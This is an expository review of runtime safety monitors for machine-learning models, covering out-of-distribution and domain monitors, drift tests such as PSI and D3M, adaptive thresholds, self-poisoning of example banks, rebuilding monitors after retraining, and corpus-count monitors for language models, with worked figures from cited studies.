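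Guérin and colleagues tested a network that classified small photographs, and it was right on 93.7% of the originals. When they brightened the photographs by a factor of 2, accuracy fell to 80.4%, and at factors of 3 and 4 it fell to 55.2% and 37.9%. These figures don't show where "out of distribution" begins. A detector that rejected every photograph brightened by a factor of 2 would discard about four correct answers for every error, and one that accepted all the originals would let through errors on 6.3% of them.

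Guérin and colleagues tested how much this matters by simulating a perfect OOD detector, using the known origin of each image. They ran it in 54 scenarios, combining two network designs with 27 sets of unfamiliar images. Some sets showed objects from classes the network did not know, so every answer on them was wrong. Even there, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of all errors in the median scenario, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. It did worse on degraded images and on adversarial attacks (small malicious changes meant to fool the network), where it also rejected many correct answers.

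The share of errors that an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector catches depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 700 of 10,000 familiar images and on every novel image. If there are also 10,000 novel images, a perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of the 10,700 errors, or 93%. If there are only 100 novel images, the detector catches 100 of 800 errors, or 12.5%. Benchmarks usually contain many novel images, whereas a well-chosen training set is supposed to make them rare in use.

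Rankings on OOD detection benchmarks can also mislead about how well monitors catch errors. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors and found that the box monitor caught the largest share of errors, but this advantage did not appear when they scored the monitors on detecting OOD images. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several later studies in which methods optimised for OOD detection generally did worse at detecting failures. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) argues for testing classifiers on familiar and unfamiliar inputs together, because a deployed system receives both.

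Real detectors can also miss unfamiliar inputs, because an unfamiliar input can produce familiar features. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs, which it was certain to misclassify because it had no dog class. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing, so it gave almost no indication that the inputs were new or the outputs wrong. The network had not needed to tell cats from dogs during training, so it produced similar features for both.

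### The case for rejecting unfamiliar inputs anyway

Safety engineers have a good reason to reject unfamiliar inputs, even ones the model would have handled correctly. If a pedestrian detector trained without dusk images works at dusk, nobody knew beforehand that it would, and an untested success gives no assurance about the next dusk image. Hodge and colleagues describe safety claims as conditional on the operational design domain, so nobody can assume the guarantees hold outside it. Similarly, the European aviation regulator asks applicants to monitor whether inputs stay within the range and distribution for which "performance is guaranteed", in guidance quoted in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025).

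Torens and colleagues tested this approach on a drone that used a model to detect people on a landing site. They chose limits on altitude, speed and camera angle, partly from the available training data, and then flew both inside and outside them. Across a labelled sample from all flights, 74% of the model's detections were correct and it found 51% of the people. Within the limits, these figures rose to 96% and 87%. Some flights went well beyond the limits, to 80 metres instead of 50 or with the camera tilted 45 degrees instead of 10, so the result is weaker evidence about inputs just outside them.

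The reply justifies a boundary around the conditions developers have tested, which may differ from those in the training data. If the company tests its detector on 2,000 labelled dusk images and finds that it works, it has reason to accept dusk images without retraining. An OOD monitor built from the training images would still reject them unless someone added the test images to its reference statistics. Rejecting an input is also justified only if doing so is safer than using an unproven answer. Torens and colleagues note that falsely detecting a person need not endanger an air taxi that can land elsewhere, but may endanger one that has no other place to land.

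None of this helps with errors on familiar inputs. Hodge and colleagues distinguish gaps in the data, such as the rare traffic sign mentioned earlier, from gaps in the model, such as a sign the network failed to learn because of its training settings. An input's distance from the training data may reveal gaps in the data, but it is not directly related to gaps in the model.

### Three monitors on a landing aircraft

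Dario and colleagues tested both kinds of monitor, along with a check of the declared domain, on the runway-detection task described earlier. They discarded the training images outside the declared domain, which left 7,868 synthetic images of 27 runways. Because images of the same runway are very similar, they split the set by runway, using 6,410 images of 22 runways for training and 1,458 images of the other five for validation. They then fine-tuned a small object detector, YOLOv5-n.

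The three monitors introduced earlier ran in sequence, and any of them could reject an image. The ODD monitor checked position and attitude, then the OOD monitor used four image properties, and last the model-error (OMS) monitor used boxes drawn around the network's internal values for correct detections.

The test set had 2,212 synthetic images, each showing one of 79 runways, none of which appeared in training or validation. Dario and colleagues counted the model as wrong if it missed the runway or reported one that matched nothing. A match required the predicted box and the true one to share at least 70% of their combined area, a stricter standard than the usual 50%. Without monitors, the model was wrong on 20.2% of the images.

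The three measures of success have a more general form than the shares of images given earlier. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, start from a safety return *S* and a mission return *M*, which add up how safe the system is and how much of its task it completes after each prediction. Averaged over the declared domain, with likely inputs counting for more,

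safety gain = *S*(model with monitor) − *S*(model alone)

residual hazard = *S*(perfect model) − *S*(model with monitor)

availability cost = *M*(model alone) − *M*(model with monitor)

In this form, missing a pedestrian in the road can count for more than missing one on the pavement, and a needless rejection can reduce safety as well as availability. Dario and colleagues simplify this by counting every accepted error as equally dangerous and every rejection as safe, so each measure becomes a proportion of images.

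The table gives their results as percentages of all test images. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of rejected images that the model got wrong.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | – |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22 |
| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21 |
| OMS | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 38 |
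| ODD + OOD | 7.4 | 12.7 | 27.5 | 21 |
| ODD + OMS | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 27 |
| OOD + OMS | 7.1 | 13.1 | 20.2 | 26 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 24 |

Together, the three monitors missed errors on 10.5% of the images and rejected correct outputs on 31.1%. Dario and colleagues stress that the monitors complement one another, since adding a second or third always caught more errors. They also conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

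In the last column, only the OMS monitor did clearly better than rejecting images at random, which would have given 20%. The OOD monitor's 21% is no better than chance on a test of this size. Together, the three monitors rejected 41% of the images and caught 48% of the errors, but the model was still wrong on 18% of the images they accepted.

That column also shows when the assumption that rejections are safe starts to matter. If each rejection carries a hazard of *c*, as a fraction of the hazard of an accepted error, the net gain from all three monitors is 0.097 − 0.408*c*, which is negative once *c* exceeds 0.24. The aircraft would therefore be safer without these monitors if breaking off a landing were a quarter as dangerous as using a wrong runway position.

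### Rejections on new runways

Figures from Dario and colleagues allow a rough comparison, which they do not make themselves, between the OOD monitor's rejection rate and the rate its limits imply. On its own, the monitor rejected 19.1% of the ordinary test images (4.1% errors plus 15.0% correct cases). They give 1% as an example of the quantile used for each property, without stating whether this covers one end of the curve or both. With four properties, the limits should reject at most 4% of images from the training distribution if they cut off 1% in total for each property, or at most 8% if they cut off 1% at each end. The observed rate was more than twice the higher figure.

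Images from outside the declared domain do not explain the difference. Adding the OOD monitor to the ODD monitor raised rejections from 20.5% to 34.9% of all images, so the OOD monitor rejected about 18% of the images that the ODD monitor had accepted. The limits would have to cut off at least 4.5% per property to reject images like those in training at that rate. The comparison therefore fails only if the quantile was much larger than the one in the example.

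The new runways are a likely cause of the extra rejections. The monitor's curves were fitted to thousands of images but only 22 runways, and a runway's surroundings affect the brightness, colour and edges of every image that shows it. Images of a new runway are therefore not exchangeable with the training images, even if the runways are a fair sample. A developer could calibrate on the highest score for each runway, but with five validation runways the conformal rule cannot limit the chance of a false alarm on a new runway to less than one in six. A 1% limit would require 99 validation runways. Poorly fitted curves could also have caused extra rejections, and counting rejections on the training images would show whether they did.

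### Fog, blur and noise

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues degraded every test image in 15 ways, using five kinds of corruption at three levels each. The ODD monitor could not detect the corruption because the recorded position and attitude stayed the same. The table shows how the OOD monitor treated images the model got right and images it got wrong, as percentages calculated from the published shares.

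| Images | Model wrong | Wrong cases rejected | Correct cases rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| Mild fog | 24 | 37 | 41 |
| Severe fog | 29 | 96 | 94 |
| Mild noise | 32 | 100 | 99.7 |
| Severe noise | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Severe defocus blur | 62 | 100 | 100 |
| Medium frosted blur | 39 | 16 | 22 |
| Severe frosted blur | 41 | 70 | 73 |

In each row, the monitor rejected right and wrong cases at nearly the same rate. It detected the corruption but gave little indication of which corrupted images the model would get right. The monitor's usefulness therefore depends on how much the corruption reduces the model's accuracy. Under severe noise, 82% of the rejections prevented an error. Under severe fog, the model was still right on 71% of the images, and the monitor rejected nearly all of those too.

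Medium frosted blur, by contrast, almost doubled the model's errors, but the monitor rejected no more images than it did without corruption, presumably because the blur hardly changed the four properties.

Dario and colleagues consider the high rejection rate acceptable because such corruptions are rare in practice. That is doubtful for fog, which is common at some airports and makes a landing aid especially useful. But their declared domain excluded fog, and the ODD monitor had no weather data to enforce this, so the OOD monitor enforced it instead. On this view, rejecting the foggy images did not reduce service within the declared domain. If the operator wants to fly in fog, the model's results on those images provide initial test evidence, though the fog was simulated.

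The OMS monitor, the most selective on ordinary images, caught only 6% of the errors under severe noise. In many cases it may have had nothing to check, because its boxes apply to detections and a missed runway produces no detection. Dario and colleagues recommend filtering out clearly abnormal images first and using the OMS monitor on the rest.

### Learning from recorded errors

Developers can make a monitor track errors more directly by giving it examples of them. The easiest step is to remove misclassified examples from the data that defines normal behaviour. When Guérin and colleagues did this for a simple box monitor, the average share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, and the share of its alarms that were genuine barely changed. The gain was small partly because there was little to remove. One of their networks misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images.

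A more ambitious approach is to train the monitor to predict errors. *TRIM* (2026) does this for a detector that locates objects in 3D scans. It runs the detector on labelled scans and marks a frame as an error if the detector missed at least one real object. It then trains a second network to predict that mark from the detector's internal activations over several consecutive frames. In use, the second network needs only the activations. Another version predicts errors a set number of frames ahead, which gives the system time to react.

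Novelty scores can serve as inputs to such a monitor. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) describes a method that combines nearest-neighbour distance with two measures of the network's confidence to predict the size of the model's error. The labelled errors determine how much weight the method gives to distance from the training data.

These monitors need labelled images that developers did not use to train the network, because its few errors on training images may not resemble its errors on new ones. If the pedestrian detector errs on 5% of new images, developers need about 20,000 labelled images to collect 1,000 errors, plus more to test the monitor. The record of which images the detector got wrong applies to only one version of the model, because another version will make different mistakes.

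Developers can produce errors faster by degrading images on purpose, as long as they know what to simulate. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* tested this for alarm thresholds, using 24 monitors and nine threats that included unknown classes, blur and adversarial attacks. For each threat, the researchers set the threshold on ordinary images alone, or added examples of that threat, of the other eight, or of all nine. They chose the threshold that maximised either the F1 score, which balances missed errors against false alarms, or

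g-mean = √(share of errors rejected × share of correct answers accepted)

Ordinary images plus examples of the relevant threat gave the best thresholds. Adding those examples to a mixture that already included the other eight threats made no significant difference. Without examples of the relevant threat, ordinary images alone did at least as well as ordinary images plus the other eight threats. In the case the researchers examined closely, the mixture spread the scores too widely. Some degraded images looked strange but caused no error, and some attacks caused errors without looking strange. Generic corruptions are therefore a poor substitute for a hazard analysis that identifies the likely threats.

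*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes a tool that alters successful simulated robot demonstrations so that they fail, and reports that a model trained on the results could also recognise failures on real robots. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) cautions that it may be difficult to collect data on every way a robot can fail. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) uses no failures in training, yet reports an AUROC of 90.9% for telling failed attempts from successful ones, which is comparable with the results of monitors trained on failures.

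## Updating the monitor when the model, the data or the world changes

Developers build a monitor for one version of a model, one training set and one period of use. A car company may later retrain its pedestrian detector, add snow images to the training set, or sell the car in a country with different street lighting. Each change makes a different part of the monitor out of date.

### Retraining moves the features

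Retraining changes the activations that a network produces for an image, even when its answer stays the same, so a monitor's old threshold is no longer reliable. Suppose a monitor uses two features. Ordinary street scenes cluster around (10, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, and the alarm threshold is a distance of 4 from that mean. If the same scenes cluster around (0, 10) after retraining, they lie about 14 from the stored mean and all raise alarms. Developers would notice this immediately, but they could easily miss the opposite error. If the intervals of a box monitor all start at zero and retraining halves the activations, far more unfamiliar inputs will fall inside the old boxes without raising an alarm.

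*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measured how often updates break probes, small linear classifiers that read a language model's activations to detect, for example, harmful requests or personal data. Duan trained probes on two models, froze the probes, and retested them after 12 kinds of model update, making 2,520 comparisons. Quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, cut AUROC by five points or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new data, did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method, and left AUROC below 70% in about 14%.

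The updated models usually still encoded the information the probes needed. New probes trained on a sample of the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also repaired old probes without labels, by running the same text through the old and new models and fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, although a repair only had to regain half of the lost AUROC or raise AUROC above 70% to count as successful.

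Some monitors keep working after the model is retrained, without being changed. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) cites an earlier finding that probes trained on a base model often work on its instruction-tuned version. Whether a monitor keeps working may also depend on which layer it reads. *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* (2025) compared successive versions of language models and found similar activations in the attention layers but notable differences in the feed-forward layers. Developers still have to test each monitor after each update.

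### New training data and a changed world

New training data can leave the old monitor too strict. Suppose the company retrains its detector with 5,000 snow images. A monitor that uses brightness and saturation does not depend on the network's features, so its scores stay the same. But it still compares snowy streets with the old training set, which had no snow, so it rejects many images that the detector can now handle. *Into the Unknown* (Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger, 2020) makes the same point about classifiers that learn new classes. Unless developers also update the monitor, it cannot distinguish newly learned classes from those still unknown.

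Extending the old statistics takes less work than rebuilding them. *Learning After Model Deployment* (2025) describes a Mahalanobis monitor that takes its features from a fixed pre-trained network, adds a mean for each new class and keeps the original covariance matrix. However, a mean computed from a few images is imprecise. With 512 Gaussian features and a threshold that gives 1% false alarms on classes with many training images, estimating a class mean from 20 images raises that class's false-alarm rate to about 6.5%. Further examples can enlarge a monitor's boxes but never shrink them, so if a retrained detector gets worse at something it used to handle, developers have to build new boxes to make the monitor stricter.

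The world can also change while the model, its training data and the monitor stay the same. Live cases then stop being exchangeable with the calibration cases, so the false-alarm guarantee no longer holds. *Renormaly* (2026) separates two possible causes of the resulting errors in defect detection. New imaging conditions may hide the signs of a defect, in which case developers have to retrain the detector. They may instead shift the features of all images in the same way, so that only the stored reference is out of date. By rebuilding the reference from just 16 normal images of the new conditions, the researchers found that the outdated reference was the main cause.

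That remedy is riskier when the monitor guards a separate model, because it stops the alarms without improving the pedestrian detector, just as adding snow to a schema does. Developers therefore need to test the detector on labelled images from the new conditions before they let the monitor accept those conditions.

### Testing a batch for drift

Most of the monitors described so far check one input at a time. A *drift test* compares a batch of recent inputs with a reference set and can detect changes that can't be seen in any single input. A monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate should flag about 10 of 1,000 ordinary images from separate drives. If it flags 30, chance is very unlikely to be the reason, even if none of the 30 images looks remarkable. Like the skew check described earlier, a drift test does not identify which images to refuse.

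One common measure in industry is the population stability index (PSI). Developers divide a feature's values into bins and compute

PSI = Σᵢ (*qᵢ* − *pᵢ*) ln(*qᵢ* / *pᵢ*)

where *pᵢ* and *qᵢ* are the shares of the reference data and of the new batch in bin *i*. A customary limit is 0.2. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with no drift at all. With 50 records a day, PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 200 records it did so on 1.6 days on average, and with 300 on none. Small batches cause false alarms because, with ten bins and 50 records, random variation alone produces an average PSI of about 0.18 for each feature. A quiet test can be useless too. A kernel-based test in the same study raised very few false alarms but also missed nearly all of the real drift.

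Even a reliable drift test raises alarms about harmless changes. Let *M* be the set of inputs that the model gets wrong. If the correct answer for each input stays the same, then

change in error rate = *Q(M)* − *P(M)*

where *P* and *Q* are the probabilities of an input falling in *M* before and after the shift. Only traffic that moves into or out of *M* affects accuracy, whereas a drift test responds to movement anywhere. If a fleet moves from residential streets to main roads and the detector is wrong on 2% of images from each, the inputs change a great deal and the error rate does not change at all.

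Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, compared drift tests on 14 shifts, seven of which barely reduced accuracy or even improved it. The widely used deep-kernel MMD test raised an alarm on nearly every batch in five of those seven, including one where accuracy rose by nine points. Their proposed method, CALD, was more selective but still raised alarms on more than 90% of batches in two of the seven. They also argue that a monitor that uses only features cannot track harm perfectly, because it cannot locate *M*.

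### D3M: testing for harmful drift

D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring), described by Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, is designed to detect only the shifts that reduce accuracy. Many different classifiers could fit the same training data. If they give different answers for an input, the training data doesn't determine the answer, so the deployed model's answer is partly a guess. D3M therefore measures how strongly plausible alternative classifiers disagree with the deployed model on a batch of inputs.

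During training, developers give the network a final layer that outputs a probability distribution over the class scores instead of a single set of scores. The model's answer is the class with the highest average probability. Sampling from the distribution produces alternative answers.

In the calibration stage, they draw a batch of *m* ordinary held-out inputs, without labels, and sample 5,000 alternative sets of answers. For each set *k* they compute the share of inputs on which it differs from the model, and they keep the largest share:

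φ = maxₖ (1/*m*) × (number of inputs on which set *k* differs from the model)

They repeat this for 1,000 batches and store the 1,000 values of φ. After deployment, D3M computes φ the same way for each live batch and raises an alarm if φ reaches the 1 − α quantile of the stored values. The user chooses α, the false-alarm rate on ordinary batches. If α is 5% and 95% of the calibration batches of 50 had a φ below 0.30, a live batch with a φ of 0.38 raises an alarm. A hospital needs only the model and the stored values to run the test, so it doesn't have to keep the patient records the model was trained on.

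Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three shifts known to reduce accuracy: heart-disease records from new hospitals, a new collection of small photographs, and tissue slides from a new hospital. The table shows the percentage of batches that triggered an alarm at α = 10%.

| Batch size | Heart records | Photographs | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38 | 40 | 89 |
| 20 | 25 | 45 | 93 |
| 50 | 69 | 74 | 99 |
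| 100 | 93 | 91 | 100 |
| 200 | 99 | 99 | 100 |

Detectron is an earlier disagreement method that needs the training data and fine-tunes a model for each batch. With batches of 50, it detected 82%, 83% and 96%. D3M's results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points for heart records at that batch size.

These figures are probably optimistic. Nguyen and colleagues counted only runs in which the false-alarm rate on ordinary data stayed below 10%, and repeated the experiment until they had ten. They also chose settings that detected the harmful shifts well, which a hospital cannot do for a shift that has not happened yet.

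They then used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals to predict death within 14 days. A model trained on earlier years lost little or no accuracy in later ones, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and mixed patients over 85 into the test data, accuracy fell and D3M detected the change. All the competing tests detected it too, so the age experiment is weak evidence that D3M is better at recognising harmful changes.

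The theory assumes that the correct answer for any given input stays the same. If a new treatment saves patients whose test results used to predict death, the model's predictions for them become wrong, but the alternatives still agree with it because they were trained on the same old records. D3M can also fail when the alternatives disagree with the model more on ordinary data than on the new data. The proven detection rate is then only proportional to the false-alarm rate, no matter how large the batch is. A more accurate model makes this failure less likely.

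The proof by Nguyen and colleagues that disagreement implies a loss of accuracy also has a gap. They assume that the shift changes the probability of any event by at most κ, and they require disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the model's error rate on ordinary data. But disagreement is itself an event, so its probability can rise by at most κ, and no model that makes errors can meet the condition. The proof therefore does not rule out alarms on shifts where the alternatives disagree but the model is right.

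### Thresholds that follow live traffic

Developers can also adjust the alarm threshold for single inputs to recent traffic. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) found that fixed thresholds set on training data for a 10% false-alarm rate produced a rate of 19.4% across 96 combinations of network and data. Balachandran attributes the excess to drift, though some of it may come from the usual bias of scores computed on training data.

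The proposed correction needs no labels. Let α be the false-alarm budget and π the share of live inputs that are truly unusual. The monitor flags the highest-scoring fraction α(1 − π) of recent traffic. Even if every flagged input were normal, the false-alarm rate among normal inputs would be α(1 − π)/(1 − π) = α. With a 10% budget and 5% unusual inputs, the monitor flags 9.5% of traffic. In practice, the monitor estimates an upper limit for π from the scores and subtracts a margin for sampling error.

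In 1,695 tests where the old threshold gave clearly too many false alarms, the corrected one always kept the false alarm rate within the budget, at an average of 4.2%. It caught a median of about two thirds of the unusual inputs that an ideal threshold would have caught. Small budgets need a lot of traffic because the method's margin alone can exceed them. With the confidence parameter at 0.05, a monitor with a 1% budget flags nothing unless it has more than about 18,000 recent scores.

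Some of the lost detection is unavoidable. If a fleet's scores rise, its ordinary streets may have become darker, or some of its lenses may have fogged up. Balachandran proves that these two explanations can produce identical unlabelled scores. Any method that guarantees the false-alarm rate when the streets are darker can therefore catch at most α/(π + α(1 − π)) of the unusual inputs when lenses are fogged, where α is the false-alarm budget and π is the share of inputs that are unusual. With a 10% budget and 5% unusual inputs, the limit is 69%.

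### Self-poisoning

Some detectors add live inputs to their stored examples. Those that store normal examples add the inputs that look most normal, so they can gradually come to accept unusual inputs as normal. Those that store unusual examples add the inputs that look most unusual, so they can come to flag normal inputs as unusual. Balachandran calls this *self-poisoning*, because each wrong entry makes similar wrong entries more likely.

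Let ρ be the share of wrong entries in the bank. In all 96 combinations, the share of wrong inputs among new entries closely followed a straight line:

*q(ρ)* = *a* + *bρ*

where *a* is the error rate of a clean bank and *b* measures how strongly existing errors cause new ones. If *b* is below 1, ρ settles at *a*/(1 − *b*), or at 1 if that is smaller. If *b* is 1 or more, the bank ends up entirely wrong. With *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.5, only 10% of the entries would be wrong. The measured values were about 0.05 and 0.945, which give 91%.

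Detectors that add a fixed fraction of every batch to a bank of unusual examples are most at risk when unusual inputs are rare and arrive in bursts. When a batch contains only normal inputs, every example they add is an error. When traffic was bursty and at most 10% of inputs were unusual, these detectors lost 16 points of AUROC on average, and more than 90% of the examples in their banks were actually normal. Detectors that updated a bank of normal examples lost only about three points.

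To keep wrong entries from causing others, Balachandran judges every candidate against a fixed reserve of confirmed normal examples, using a fixed score, and never against the growing bank. In 4,800 test runs, at most 11% of the entries were wrong. However, the larger bank did not improve detection in these tests, so a fixed detector would have done just as well. The reserve also goes out of date when the world changes, and people then have to confirm new normal examples to replace it.

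### From alarms back to training data

Flagged inputs are a natural source of new training data. In the framework of Lukina and colleagues, a person labels the inputs the monitor queries, and both the classifier and the monitor learn from the labels. But developers see only the mistakes that trigger an alarm.

Suppose a pedestrian detector processes 100,000 images. It is wrong on 300 of 1,000 dusk images and on 1,980 of 99,000 ordinary ones. The monitor flags 80% of the dusk images and 1% of the ordinary ones, regardless of whether the detector was right. Developers label the 1,790 flagged images and find about 260 errors, of which only 20 come from ordinary scenes. Across all 100,000 images, ordinary scenes account for 87% of the errors. Retraining on the flagged images may improve the detector at dusk, but it will do little to reduce errors in ordinary scenes.

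Labelling a random sample of unflagged images corrects this view. In the example, a sample of 2,000 would contain about 41 errors, enough for a rough estimate of how many the monitor misses. *DriftGuard* (2026), a paper on moderating toxic text, recommends updating a model with informative examples rather than random recent ones. This makes sense for choosing training data, but developers still need the random sample to measure performance.

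Alarms can distort the calibration set as well. If developers calibrate only on images that raised no alarm, they leave out the highest scores. A new threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary images then flags 1.99%, and after five such rounds it flags about 5.9%. Calibrating only on flagged images makes the threshold much too high. The calibration set should be a fresh sample of all acceptable traffic, including acceptable images that raised an alarm.

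Developers also have to replace any calibration images that they have moved into the training set or that come from conditions the system no longer encounters. They can keep the rest, but they must recompute every score that depends on the retrained network and redo any error records made with the old model.

### Rebuilding the monitor after retraining

Retraining may also require changing the declared domain, which *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard et al., 2026) describes as costly and slow for railway systems. Once developers have settled the domain, they can rebuild the monitor in the order below. Each step depends on earlier results, so if a test fails, developers need to correct the fault and repeat every step after it.

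| Step | Test to pass before continuing |
|---|---|
| 1. Fix the model version and record its training data | The counts in the record match the files that the training run used |
| 2. Separate calibration and test images from training images | No image, drive or near-duplicate appears in more than one set |
| 3. Recompute features and reference statistics | The deployed code reproduces the stored scores, and a box monitor accepts every image that built it |
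| 4. Score the calibration images and set the threshold | The false-alarm rate on other held-out images lies within the spread expected for a calibration set of that size |
| 5. Measure which of the new model's errors the monitor catches | The monitor catches the required share, accepts newly supported conditions and rejects unsupported ones |
| 6. Recalibrate the batch test | The false-alarm rate on unseen ordinary batches stays within its limit |
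| 7. Run the new model and monitor on live traffic without letting them control the system | The alarm rate is close to that in step 4, and a labelled random sample shows an acceptable error rate among accepted inputs |

For D3M, Nguyen and colleagues suggest adding calibration rounds or changing the method's settings if the test in step 6 fails. After step 7, developers should release the model and monitor together, because pairing a new version of one with an old version of the other brings back the mismatch in features.

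## Monitors for language models, whose training data is hard to describe

Rebuilding a monitor starts with a record of the training data. For the pedestrian detector, this means tagging 100,000 images with a handful of attributes. A language model learns from trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and no agreed list of attributes exists for that much text. People outside the company that trained the model usually know very little about the data. The model card for OpenAI's *gpt-oss*, a family of models that anyone can download, describes the pretraining data as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, and a cutoff of June 2024. An engineer could tell from this that the data doesn't cover an event in 2026, but not whether it covers Icelandic tax law.

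Language models also learn in stages, each with its own data. Developers first build a *tokenizer*, the program that splits text into tokens, from a sample of text. They then pretrain the model to predict the next token in a much larger collection, and train it further on instructions, conversations and graded answers. Many add a safety classifier with its own training examples. "In distribution" therefore means something different for each dataset.

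| Data | What it shapes | Example of an unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer data | Which strings get a token of their own | A chemical name that splits into many short pieces |
| Pretraining data | Factual knowledge and internal features | A film that few web pages mention |
| Later training data | How the model answers and what it refuses | A kind of request that no trainer wrote an example of |
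| Safety classifier data | How the classifier scores a conversation | A prompt a hundred times longer than any example |

### Counting names in the corpus

When the pretraining data is public, a monitor can search it directly. *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents such a monitor for OLMo-2, a family of models whose developers published all 4 trillion tokens of pretraining text. The monitor determines when the model should look for outside evidence instead of relying on what it learned.

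The first check takes place before the model answers. The system extracts the names in the question and looks up how often each one occurs in the corpus. If the average is below 1,000, it searches Wikipedia and adds the results to the prompt. The second check follows each sentence the model writes. A small language model extracts the sentence's claims as triples (*h*, *r*, *t*), where *r* is a relation between two names, such as "directed by". The monitor counts the passages of 1,000 tokens that contain both names and raises an alarm if

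min over claims (*h*, *r*, *t*) of count(*h*, *t*) < 1

At least one claim therefore connects two names that never occur together in the corpus. The system then searches for *h* and *r* and rewrites the sentence.

In one test, the system had to name the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. The film's name is rare, so the system searched first, and the model correctly named Xawery Żuławski as the director. It then invented a mother, Anna Żuławski. The two names never occur together in the corpus, so the system searched again and found the right answer, Małgorzata Braunek. A competing method that relied on the model's uncertainty accepted a made-up director because the model's uncertainty about the name was low.

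On 1,000 questions of this kind, the smallest OLMo-2 model answered 20.1% correctly without searching, 25.3% with the best competing method and 32.7% with the corpus counts. Without searching, it answered about 12% of questions correctly when the names in them occurred 50 times or fewer on average in the corpus, and about 25% when they occurred more often. Accuracy did not rise steadily above 50 occurrences.

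Min and colleagues chose zero joint occurrences as one threshold because its meaning is clear, and 1,000 mentions as the other, a default that worked about as well as any value up to 10 million. They did not derive either from a false-alarm budget. By their counts, about three quarters of the test questions fall below 1,000 mentions, so the first check raises an alarm on most of them. This is acceptable because each alarm leads only to a quick search.

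The second check has the same weakness as the table of attribute pairs for the pedestrian detector. It can confirm that two names occur together, but not that the claimed relation between them is true. In wrong answers to two sets of questions, the check caught 95 of 183 false sentences for one set and 95 of 202 for the other. In about 60% to 70% of the misses, the two names occurred together but the model had stated the wrong relation between them. When Min and colleagues also required the whole phrase to occur in the corpus, the check caught 81% and 77%, but the system searched 39% to 51% more often. An exact-phrase check also flags true statements that are worded differently in the corpus. Even the simpler check can raise an alarm because the model wrote "NYC" where the corpus has "New York City".

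The method also helped models with undisclosed training data. Using the OLMo-2 corpus as a stand-in, Min and colleagues reached 50.0% accuracy with Qwen2.5-32B and 59.7% with GPT-5-chat, compared with 35.9% and 51.0% for the best competing method. They attribute this to the large overlap between collections of web text. The gains show that the counts help decide when to search, but they don't show how closely the two corpora match. A company that trained its model on private medical records would get many needless alarms about facts found only in those records. The counts also leave out everything the model learned in later training stages.

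Running such a monitor takes less computation than one might expect from the size of the corpus. The index occupies about 28 terabytes of disk space and takes about 100 hours to build on 128 processors, but a lookup takes milliseconds and needs no graphics processor.

### Tokens that training hardly touched

When a tokenizer and its model are trained on different data, the vocabulary can include tokens that the model rarely saw in training. Most tokenizers use *byte-pair encoding*. The algorithm starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring units in a sample of text into a new token, until the vocabulary reaches a set size. A string that is common in the sample gets its own token even if it hardly occurs in the model's training text.

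Each token has an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents it inside the model. In most models, training adjusts a token's input embedding only when the token appears in the text. If a token never appears, its embedding keeps its small random starting values, or shrinks towards zero if the developers use weight decay, which steadily reduces weights. When a user types that token's text, the model receives an embedding with no learned meaning. It may be unable to repeat the text, or may write about something else.

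Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found such tokens without access to the training data. They named the paper after "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that has its own token in GPT-2's vocabulary. For models with separate input and output embeddings, they ranked tokens by the length of the input embedding, shortest first. Other models use one set of embeddings for both purposes, and there they used the distance

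*dᵢ* = 1 − (*Eᵢ* · *u*) / (‖*Eᵢ*‖ ‖*u*‖)

where *Eᵢ* is the embedding of token *i* and *u* is the average embedding of tokens known to be unused. A small distance suggests that the token is unused too. They then took the most suspicious 2% of tokens and prompted the model to repeat each one. If the model never gave the token a probability of 1% or more, they counted it as confirmed.

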